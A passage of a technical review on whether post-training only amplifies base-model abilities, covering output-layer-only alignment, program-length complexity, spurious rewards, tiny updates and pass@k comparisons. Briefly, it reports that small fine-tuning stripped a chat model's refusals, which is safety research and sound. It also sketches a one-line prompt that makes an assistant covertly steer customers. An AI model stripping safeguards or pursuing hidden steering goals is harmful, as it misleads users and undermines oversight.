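Scores on the direct questions mean little after SFT because the models had trained on those questions. They had not trained on the multihop questions, so the rise in multihop scores from 12% to 37% shows that fine-tuning added facts the models could then use, most of which they could not have learned in pretraining. A hundred new facts don't contradict the hypothesis, however, because it includes the qualifier "almost entirely".

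Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that training a model to reason helps it absorb new knowledge. The table supports this better for facts given in the prompt, where the trained copy gained 44 points and the base model gained 22. With SFT, the trained copy gained 28 points and the base model 25, so most of the trained copy's lead existed before it was trained on the news.

### Changing only the output layer

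*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin et al., 2025) tries to measure how much of alignment is superficial. A language model's layers convert the text so far into a list of numbers, and a final matrix converts that list into a score for each possible next token. Chen and colleagues kept the base model's layers fixed and trained only an adjustment to the final matrix, to bring the base model's token probabilities as close as possible to the chat model's. They define superficial knowledge as whatever this adjustment can reproduce, because the adjustment changes which token the model picks but not how the model processes the text.

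They applied the method to Llama 2 and compared it with, among others, a copy of the base model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples. Each table cell gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models, in that order.

| Test | Base model | LIMA examples | New output layer only | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems solved | 4%, 7% | 6%, 11% | 14%, 23% | 23%, 32% |
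| Answers both truthful and informative | 34%, 23% | 42%, 51% | 66%, 55% | 68%, 71% |
| Harmful responses to dangerous requests | 66%, 80% | 84%, 82% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

The new output layer reproduced all of the chat model's improvement in safety and reduced the score on a separate test of toxic language to zero. It recovered a little over half of the improvement in mathematics. On truthfulness, it nearly matched the smaller chat model but recovered only two thirds of the larger one's improvement.

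In one test problem, a customer buys 3 dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, it worked step by step and got the right subtotals, $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694. Chen and colleagues regard the step-by-step layout as superficial and the correct addition as deeper.

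The remaining gap shows that matching the chat model on mathematics requires changes below the output layer. But those changes may not have added anything new. The base model sometimes gets arithmetic right, and getting it to do so more reliably could also require adjusting those layers.

Training gave the model a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, which it could already tell apart from ordinary ones. The new output layer can respond only to distinctions that the fixed layers already compute, so the base model must already have represented some difference between the two kinds of request. But it had little tendency to refuse before training, and the smaller base model gave harmful responses to 66% of the dangerous requests.

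The models trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples were no safer than the base models. Only 13 of the examples dealt with toxic or malicious prompts. A small set of examples can teach a model how an assistant generally responds without teaching it a disposition that few of them cover.

The disposition was also easy to remove. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller chat model on a small dataset that changes the assistant's stated identity, its rate of harmful responses rose from 0% to 96%. A version of their output correction, extracted before this fine-tuning, lowered the rate to 8%.

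### Measuring adaptation by program length

These studies measure how small post-training is in different ways, by counting examples, changed tokens or retrained layers. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) puts these measures on one scale, the length of a computer program.

They define a task as a set of inputs, the probability of each input and a rule for scoring outputs. For school mathematics, the inputs are word problems and the rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The complexity of task T at performance δ is then

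C(T_δ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on average

A program that solved 90% of these problems from scratch would probably be very long, since it would have to handle English as well as arithmetic. Next, they let the program use a model's parameters, θ, without counting them towards its length:

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest such program when it can also use θ

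The reduction in complexity, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), is the amount of information the model contains about the task. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that many useful tasks have high complexity on their own but low complexity given a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the performance that programs of each length can reach, without setting a threshold for "low".

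No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so the researchers build short ones by hand and treat each one's length as an upper limit on the shortest possible length. A program consists of a Python script and any data it needs, and standard software libraries don't count toward its length. Some programs contain a prompt. Others contain training examples, which the script uses to fine-tune the model before it answers, or contain a small set of extra parameters. The researchers compress prompts and examples using the model's predictions, so text that the model predicts well takes few bits. They count only the finished program, not the work of finding it.

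The tests used three open models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B, mostly as they were after the first stage of pretraining. For Olmo 3, this was before midtraining added instruction data. Without adaptation, the models solved 2.6% to 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. The script took up at least 2,800 of those bits, so the prompt or examples took up at most about 1,500. On English-to-French translation, a program of similar length raised Olmo 3 7B's score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

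Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. With a randomly initialised Olmo 3 7B, no program they tried solved more than 1.1% of the GSM8K problems. With the pretrained version, the best program solved 67.6%, but it was about 5 million bits long. With the pretrained SmolLM3, performance levelled off only at 50 billion bits, roughly the size of the whole model at 16 bits per parameter. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved little on shorter ones for either model. The researchers conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training lets much shorter programs reach it.

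That conclusion needs care because the program's length doesn't include the post-trained parameters. The program would be just as short if post-training had taught the model something new. SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K also rose from 58.4% to 82.8% after post-training. Its developers post-trained it on 37.5 billion tokens, including questions based on the GSM8K training set, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept that such data may explain part of the effect.

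Their framework reconciles much of the earlier argument. Prompts worked best among the shortest programs, training examples at medium lengths, and extra parameters among the longest. LIMA's thousand examples, the three-example prompt and the very few parameter changes reported to improve reasoning are therefore different ways of writing a short program. The continued gains that Raghavendra and colleagues found fit this account, because a short program may be enough for good performance while the last few points may require a much longer one.

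Vergara-Browne and colleagues disagree more directly with Chen and colleagues. When they retrained only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B, the resulting program was longer and less accurate than the alternatives. They see no reason to call knowledge superficial only if a single linear layer can extract it. By their measure, another method may need only a short program to bring out much of the mathematics that Chen and colleagues classed as deep.

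### Few bits and new goals

As with excess description length, a small number of bits can still contain new information. For example, the news about Miley Cyrus's song fits in fewer than 100 bytes and was not in Llama 3 8B's pretraining data.

The same is true of goals. Suppose a company adds one line to the prompt of its booking assistant: "Steer every customer towards the Lisbon office." The line has 47 characters, which is 376 bits at eight bits per character, and fewer if compressed. The assistant had no tendency to favour Lisbon before, but now it might praise the city's weather, mention delays at the Madrid office and offer to move existing bookings. Its knowledge of the two cities and of persuasion comes from pretraining, but the goal comes from the line.

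An equally short line could name Madrid instead, or tell the assistant to keep customers away from Lisbon. Before anyone wrote a prompt, the model could already understand each of these instructions and act on it, but it didn't yet have the goals they describe. If a short description were enough to make a goal "already present", the model would have had all these contradictory goals at once.

The definition of task complexity allows for this, because it measures how short a program can be, not what the model does without one. By this measure, a language model contains a great deal of information about the Lisbon task, because a program that persuaded customers without a language model would be enormous. It contains about as much about the Madrid task. This describes the model's capability and doesn't imply that it is disposed to favour either city.

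A short program can also select a response that the base model almost never gives. A program of n bits can specify one of 2^n options, so 40 bits are enough to pick out a response that the base model would give once in a trillion samples. Yet 40 bits is less than 1% of the length of the program that raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Showing that a behavior needs few bits is therefore much weaker than showing that the base model already produces it at a practical rate.

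If the company deletes the line about Lisbon, the behaviour should stop, because the goal was in the prompt, not the network's parameters. If it instead fine-tunes the assistant on several hundred conversations that favour Lisbon, the assistant may keep favouring Lisbon without any instruction. The training data might still compress to a short program, so the number of bits would not show whether the assistant had acquired an objective.

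## Reasoning gains from tiny updates, wrong rewards or no training

In ordinary RLVR, the reward depends on whether the model's answer is correct, and the optimiser can adjust billions of parameters. Several groups have removed most of the information from the reward, or let the optimiser adjust only a small fraction of the parameters, to see how much of the improvement remains. If a model improves almost as much with random rewards as with correct ones, it can't have learned the mathematics from the reward.

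### Random and incorrect rewards

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Shao, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised for mathematics, with GRPO and five different rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward | What earned it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
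| Majority vote | The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | The most common answer, on problems where that answer was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. But they did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models, and made some of them worse. The two OLMo 2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards.

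Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to a behavior they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It was right 61% of the time with code and 28% of the time with only words. Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. That shift alone would have raised accuracy to about 59%, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain. Averaged over the rewards, 58% of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from words to code.

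They also induced the habit directly by making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they gave the format reward only to answers without Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving. The incorrect reward still raised its MATH-500 score under this restriction, so code can't be the whole explanation. With correct rewards, by contrast, the use of code first rose and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words.

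GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so a random reward pushes a good answer down as often as up. Shao and colleagues attribute the tendency of random rewards to favour a model's existing habits to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with probability 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1, but a token with probability 0.1 reaches it at 0.12. Clipping therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones, and the model drifts towards what it already does most. Without clipping, separate runs improved or got worse by chance.

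Peter Chen and colleagues argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) that this bias is too small to explain the gains. In their account, a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers for the coin toss to reward.

### Memorised problems and low baselines

The gains may also be weaker evidence of better reasoning than they seem. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of RLVR with faulty rewards, cites a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had to write the rest. It reproduced the missing text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, so it had probably seen many of them in pretraining. On a benchmark free of such contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

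Shao and colleagues' results on AIME, a harder competition, support the same conclusion. On the 2024 problems, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. The 2025 problems were too recent to be in any of the models' training data. On those, the weak and spurious rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

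Yan and colleagues propose in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) that spurious rewards make the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* partly counters this by noting that the problems used for reinforcement learning do not appear in Qwen's listed training sources. However, memorised test problems would be enough to inflate the scores.

The starting scores are also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than standard evaluations did. Better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction could produce much of the claimed improvement without training. Graphcore's blog post *Spurious Rewards* gives the standard score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B as 64.3% instead of the reported 49.4%. With that baseline and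 the same final scores, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards from 29.1 to 14.2.

The model's sensitivity to prompts supports this criticism. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the team behind the original experiment, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4 points with no training. In the February 2026 version of their paper, the team warns that on Qwen models, random rewards can produce large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

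### What the starting model brings

Random rewards can also work on new problems, so contamination doesn't explain all the gains. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic word problems and used them to train OLMo 2 7B checkpoints from different points in the model's development.

After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards raised accuracy by more than half a point on average. At the end of pretraining, after about 3.9 trillion tokens, accuracy started at 2.5%. Correct rewards raised it by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards added only 4.3. After another 5 billion tokens, taken from the more task-focused data of midtraining, accuracy started at 13.5% and random rewards added an average of 26.8 points.

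The eight runs behind that average varied widely. Four finished between 59% and 77.5%, and the others gained far less. Across twelve midtraining checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, with gains above 10 points at only three checkpoints. Mao and colleagues often plot the best run at each checkpoint, but picking it requires knowing the correct answers, so the averages are better evidence of what random rewards can do.

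In another experiment, they trained the last pretraining checkpoint and the first midtraining checkpoint on the same responses with the same coin tosses. When the midtraining checkpoint wrote the responses, the pretraining checkpoint gained 2.9 points on average and the midtraining checkpoint gained 13.7. The training data was the same, so the difference must come from the models.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. As long as the prompt still asked the model to solve a maths problem and show its reasoning, the score in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, no run scored above 23%. The model could not have learned any mathematics from random questions, so in the successful runs it presumably got better at using what it already knew when asked for a solution. Mao and colleagues accept that this may only be a more reliable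 way of choosing tokens.

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi and colleagues looked for the relevant differences between models. They gave Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B the same reinforcement learning, with correct rewards, on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 2, 5, 6 and 9 make 48 as (9 − 5) × 6 × 2. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

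They identified four useful habits: checking a result, abandoning a failed approach (backtracking), setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. A player who backtracks might try 6 × 9 = 54, see that 2 and 5 can't remove the extra 6, and start again. Qwen already showed these habits before training, especially checking and backtracking, while Llama rarely did.

Gandhi and colleagues then primed Llama by fine-tuning it on a small set of solutions, written by a stronger model, that displayed these habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama performed about as well as Qwen. Priming worked even when the solutions reached wrong answers, but solutions with empty or meaningless reasoning did not help. Llama therefore seems to have lacked the habits rather than arithmetic ability. The researchers got a similar improvement by further pretraining Llama on mathematical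 text rewritten to contain more of the habits.

This supports the view that reinforcement learning amplifies what a model already has, since it strengthened habits that were common enough to earn rewards. It fits less well with the claim that all post-training only amplifies, because the priming was also post-training, and it led Llama to often use a way of working it had rarely used before.

### Training thirteen parameters

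Researchers can also keep the correct reward and restrict what training may change. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, did this with a method called TinyLoRA. For a weight matrix W in the network, the new matrix is

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vₙPₙ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of W into its main directions, and the P matrices are random. Training leaves all of these fixed and sets only the numbers v₁ to vₙ. When every matrix in the network shares the same 13 numbers, the update takes 26 bytes. The update still changes matrices throughout the network, but only in ways that 13 numbers can specify.

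With this update, GRPO raised Qwen2.5 7B Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, and an update of 120 parameters raised it to 95%. SFT with the same numbers of parameters reached 83% and 84%. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT has to fit every detail of the example solutions, relevant or not, whereas a reward gives at most one bit per rollout, and that bit is relevant.

They also trained on harder problems and averaged the scores on six mathematics tests. The table's last column is the gain from the small update divided by the gain from training every parameter.

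| Model | Parameters trained | Score before | Score after small update | Score after full training | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 13 | 40.3 | 50.1 | 55.2 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 196 | 40.3 | 53.2 | 55.2 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 16 | 32.7 | 37.1 | 48.0 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 252 | 32.7 | 45.0 | 48.0 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 196 | 37.2 | 43.7 | 59.5 | 29% |
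| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 392 | 37.2 | 52.8 | 59.5 | 70% |

The two Instruct models had already been through post-training, so the 13-parameter result doesn't show what a base model needs. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the only base model in the table, recovered a much smaller share of its gain with 196 parameters than the 7B Instruct model did, and only 80% with 100,352 parameters.

The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. In the experiment on harder problems, Morris and colleagues use a figure from another study, which puts the untrained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct at 88.2% on GSM8K instead of 76%. Training 13 parameters adds less than 4 points to that score. The gains on the harder tests are more convincing, such as the rise from 64.6% to 74.6% on MATH-500.

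Twenty-six bytes can't hold the rules of arithmetic or the answers to hundreds of test problems, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. Morris and colleagues theorize that the model has the knowledge and only needs to change its style, perhaps by giving longer answers. Larger models needed fewer parameters to get close to their best score, which fits this theory. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five.

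### One direction of change

The weight changes in full training also follow a simple path. In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B, for 500 steps of GRPO and saved the weights at every step. For each weight matrix, they found the single direction that best described its changes during training and discarded the rest. The resulting "rank-1" models kept nearly all the improvement on the MATH test.

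The distance travelled along each direction grew almost linearly with the number of training steps. The first 15–20% of training was therefore enough to estimate the directions and extrapolate the rest without further training. The extrapolated models scored 71.6%, 85.6% and 87.4% on MATH, compared with 71.5%, 85.5% and 88.5% after full training. For the largest model, extrapolation achieved about 92% of the gain from full training. Extrapolating too far could make a model much worse, and one version of Qwen3 8B fell to 22.7%.

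Unlike TinyLoRA, this still requires training to find many numbers. A direction for a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns consists of 16 million. The experiment shows that later training mostly continued what the early steps had begun. This is compatible with amplification but is not strong evidence for it, because a newly learned skill could also develop along a straight line.

### The first token of a response

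If training mainly selects a way of answering, we might expect its effects to appear early in the response. Lin and colleagues had found the largest differences between Llama 2's base and chat models there. Wei, Su and colleagues tested this for RLVR in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026). They trained Qwen3 8B Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B either on mathematics or on following explicit instructions, such as length limits. They then gave the original and trained models the same text, written by the original model, and measured how much their next-token probabilities differed at each position.

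The difference was largest at the first token for every combination of model, training and test. On AIME problems, it was 10 to 107 times as large there as in the interior of the response. At 89% to 99% of the positions that changed most, the trained model's most likely token was among the original model's top three.

An important exception was that, after training on instructions, both models tended to begin their answers to AIME problems with the word "Answer" and to give a result before any reasoning. The original Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced the first token that became most likely after training with a probability of only 0.4%, or about once in 250 samples. This counts as amplification, but of something the original model rarely did.

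The instruction-trained models solved more problems within 32 attempts on both AIME and MATH-500 when they were made to begin with step-by-step reasoning. This indicates that much of the mathematical ability they seemed to have lost was still there. The reverse test was less clear, because beginning with a direct answer hurt the original Qwen3 8B but not the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Each training setting had only one run.

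### Changing only how the model is sampled

The most economical method leaves every parameter alone. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, published in 2025, Karan and Du keep the base model and change only how they draw responses from it. If p(y) is the model's probability for a whole response y, they sample from the power distribution

p_α(y) = p(y)^α / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one and α is greater than 1. Raising probabilities to a power makes likely responses more likely and unlikely ones rarer. They mainly used α = 4.

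Lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a model's choices less random, instead sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose an answer can start with one of two tokens. Token A has probability 0.4 and always leads to the same solution. Token B has probability 0.6 but leads to six different solutions, each with an overall probability of 0.1. Raising the first-token probabilities to the power of 4 and rescaling them gives A about 16%. The power distribution compares complete responses, 0.4⁴ against six times 0.1⁴, and gives A about 98%. It therefore favours a token that leads to one likely solution over a more probable token whose probability is split among many solutions.

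The distribution is also the optimum for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty when the reward is the logarithm of the base model's own probability, p(y). The factor exp(r(y)/β) then becomes p(y)^(1/β), so the optimum is proportional to p(y)^(1 + 1/β), and β = 1/3 gives a power of 4. Karan and Du thus sample directly from a sharpened base model, with no outside information about which answers are right.

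They can't compute Z, because that would require summing over every possible response. Instead, they generate a draft, pick a random position, regenerate everything after it, and use the two versions' probabilities to decide which to keep. Repeating this many times brings the samples closer to the power distribution but requires generating several times as much text.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 from about 50% to about 75%, compared with about 79% after GRPO training on mathematics. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it reached about 57%, compared with about 54% for the GRPO model. Lowering the temperature alone gave about 69% on MATH-500, so here too part of the gain was easy to get. But the comparison with GRPO does not depend on the disputed baseline, and it shows that the base model's own probabilities contain enough information to come close to the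 trained model's score.

### What a small change can still add

All these methods bring out a great deal of ability with little or no outside information, which is good evidence that much of the measured gain from RLVR is amplification. But most of the evidence comes from a few models. Both Wei et al. studies used only Qwen models, and the 13-parameter result is strongest for Qwen. Qwen2.5-Math is an especially favourable case because it often writes code and was probably exposed to the test problems. Most of the tests are in mathematics, where a model can gain a lot by writing out its steps.

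A small update could also do more than make an old behaviour more frequent. TinyLoRA's update is 26 bytes, or 208 bits, while picking out a one-in-a-trillion response takes only about 40 bits. We therefore have to sample from the original model to find out whether it already produced a behaviour, because the size of the update can't tell us.

None of these experiments tested whether such a small update could add a preference or a goal, as a one-line prompt can. But the work on random rewards raises the possibility that training could strengthen a disposition the reward never favoured, such as agreeing with the user, if clipping makes a model drift towards its most common habits.

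## Repeated sampling of models before and after reinforcement learning

The experiments with random rewards and tiny updates suggest that much of the gain from RLVR comes from abilities the starting model already had. They don't show whether training also lets the model solve problems it couldn't solve before. To test this, researchers sample many responses to each problem from a model before and after reinforcement learning, and count how many problems each version solves at least once. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the trained model should solve more problems when each version gets one attempt, but its lead should disappear as the number of attempts grows.

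### The crossing curves

Most of the later work responds to the comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). For mathematics, the paper compares four base models (Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B, and Llama 3.1 8B) with versions that another team had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems, using a reward for correct answers only. The six benchmarks range from GSM8K to the AIME 2024 competition. The paper also tests Oat-Zero 7B and DAPO 32B, two models with high AIME scores that were trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

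Both versions of a model received the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. The temperature was 0.6, and a top-p setting of 0.95 restricted each choice to the likeliest tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. The team drew n = 128 responses per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the two smallest. If c of the n responses are correct, their estimate for that problem is

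pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. This is the share of all possible sets of k responses that contain a correct one. With 2 correct responses out of 128, for instance, pass@64 is about 75%.

The trained models scored higher when given one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts (k) rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME, a trained model led by nearly 30 points at one attempt, but this lead disappeared as k increased.

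The curves also crossed for programming and for mathematics problems with pictures. The starting models in those experiments were mostly instruction-tuned or distilled already, so the comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning but does not involve base models. The programming result is useful because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

The two versions also solved largely the same problems. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5 7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a published list of results for about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model solved 19 of those 20.

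### Whether the base model's solutions are sound

A model may reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by guessing or by making errors that cancel. Yue and colleagues therefore read the correct responses to the hardest problems, which a model answered correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model reached the right answer to 25 such problems and gave at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The trained model also reached the right answer to 25, with at least one valid solution for 23.

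For AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. The base model then had a valid solution for 5 of 6 hard problems, leaving aside one ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. The sample is small, but it makes lucky guesses an unlikely explanation for most of the base model's successes.

One of the two AIME solutions printed as correct uses a sound method, but a strict marker would reject the working because of its arithmetic errors. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items, given how many own each item, exactly two items and exactly three. Qwen2.5 7B sets up the right equation at once, but an arithmetic mistake gives it a negative number of residents. On its third try, it returns to the same equation and writes 1,924 for a sum that should be 2,024, and 805 for one that should be 905. It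 then subtracts the second number from the first, so the two errors cancel and it gets the right answer, 73.

The team also tested whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which for a response Y of T tokens is

perplexity(Y) = exp(−(1/T) × sum of log P(each token, given the text before it))

A model has low perplexity on a text when it gives the text's tokens high probabilities on average. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's responses was similar to its perplexity on the more typical of its own responses. Yue and colleagues infer from this that the trained model's reasoning was already in the base model's distribution.

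The perplexity test is much weaker evidence than the sampling, because it used only two AIME problems, with 16 responses per model to each. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so it can hide a single step that is essential but unlikely. If a 1,000-token solution contains one token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million, and the rest is ordinary text, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%, even though the base model would almost never write the solution.

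### Longer training

To follow the change during training, Yue and colleagues ran GRPO on Qwen2.5 7B themselves. They trained it on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems from Omni-MATH and kept another 821 for testing. They used eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
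|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. On the test problems, pass@1 rose by 14.9 points in the first 150 steps, and pass@256 fell by 0.8. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by only 3.2 points, and pass@256 fell by 4.4.

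The early losses are small, and whether they occur depends on the algorithm. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, and their GRPO scores in that comparison match those at step 150 above. Three of the six had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on the Omni-MATH test problems, and all six did on MATH-500. Some of these results therefore don't support the general claim that RLVR models cover fewer problems than their base models.

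The base model still overtook the trained one as k increased after each of three changes to the method. Using 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's recovered only part of the difference, so reduced randomness does not fully explain it.

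### The contrast with distillation

Yue and colleagues also tested a distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a much stronger model. It solved clearly more problems than Qwen2.5-Math-7B at every number of attempts they tested. Oat-Zero 7B, which was trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning, did not keep a lead throughout. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can give a model reasoning patterns it lacked.

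The result fits the sampling limit, but this comparison changes the source of information along with the training method, and the released models also differ in the amount and kind of training data. It shows that post-training as a whole can widen the range of problems a model can solve, but leaves open whether reinforcement learning could do the same with equally good information.

### How averages mislead

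Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the base model solves each in 5% of attempts. After training, the model solves one in 95% of attempts and never solves the other. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 47.5%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, but the trained model solves only one, so pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%. Neither average shows both the gain on one problem and the loss on the other.

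Suppose there is also a third problem, which the base model never solves and the trained model solves half the time. Pass@256 is then two thirds both before and after training, because one loss and one gain cancel out. The gain would count as creation. Pass@256 can even fall when there are gains, if the losses outnumber them, so a fall can't establish that the model learned to solve nothing new.

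*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) reports a real case much like the first example. A distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model solved two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. The difference is too large to be chance, and it was equally clear in each half of the samples.

### Counting only correct reasoning

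Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k gives credit for right answers reached by bad reasoning. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning, are correct. They compared DAPO 32B with its base model, Qwen2.5 32B. The base model had overtaken DAPO 32B on pass@k, but DAPO 32B stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for every number of attempts up to 1,024.

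They also explain how a reward for the final answer can improve the reasoning. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to a right answer, β the same chance for faulty reasoning, and q the share of responses with correct reasoning. The average reward is then qα + (1 − q)β. GRPO compares each response with this average, so before rescaling the expected advantages are

correct reasoning: (1 − q)(α − β)

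faulty reasoning: −q(α − β)

If α is greater than β, training favours correct reasoning on average. For example, if α = 0.9, β = 0.3 and q = 0.2, the average reward is 0.42. Responses with correct reasoning average 0.48 more than that, and those with faulty reasoning average 0.12 less.

The theorem assumes large groups that contain both successes and failures, so it describes amplification, in which training makes correct reasoning more frequent where the model already produces some. A lead at 1,024 attempts would be evidence of something more, because the trained model would have found valid solutions to problems for which the base model found none in 1,024 samples. The theorem alone does not explain that.

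How convincing the lead is depends on the judge's accuracy. Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to mark the reasoning, and checked its reliability by hand. Wrongly rejecting valid solutions would hurt the base model more at large K, where pass@k is supposed to detect rare solutions. Suppose the judge rejects one valid solution in five. If the base model produced only one valid solution to a problem, it would have a 20% chance of getting no credit for that problem, while a model with hundreds of valid solutions would still get credit.

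Yue and colleagues checked the base model's rare successes by hand and found valid reasoning behind most of them, although mainly for smaller models and on few problems. This partly answers the objection that the successes were lucky, as do the crossings in programming, where tests make lucky successes improbable. Results with CoT-Pass@K show that ordinary pass@k overstates what base models can do on mathematics, but not that the crossings are generally an illusion.

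### Which crossings are statistically real

Yang criticizes researchers for reading crossings off graphs without testing them. The estimates at 100 and 101 attempts, for example, use the same responses, so their errors are correlated, and separate error bars at each point can't establish that one curve passes below another. Yang instead calculates the difference between the two models on each problem and gives each problem a random weight that stays the same for every number of attempts. Repeating this thousands of times gives a confidence band for the whole curve of differences. A crossing counts only if the band lies entirely above zero at some number of attempts and entirely below zero at a larger number.

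Yang applied the test to nine publicly released models, including the four main pairs of models from the original study. The limit on each response ranged from about 3,000 to 16,000 tokens. The curves for all four pairs visibly crossed, but only Qwen2.5 7B met the criterion, and it no longer did after a correction for testing many models.

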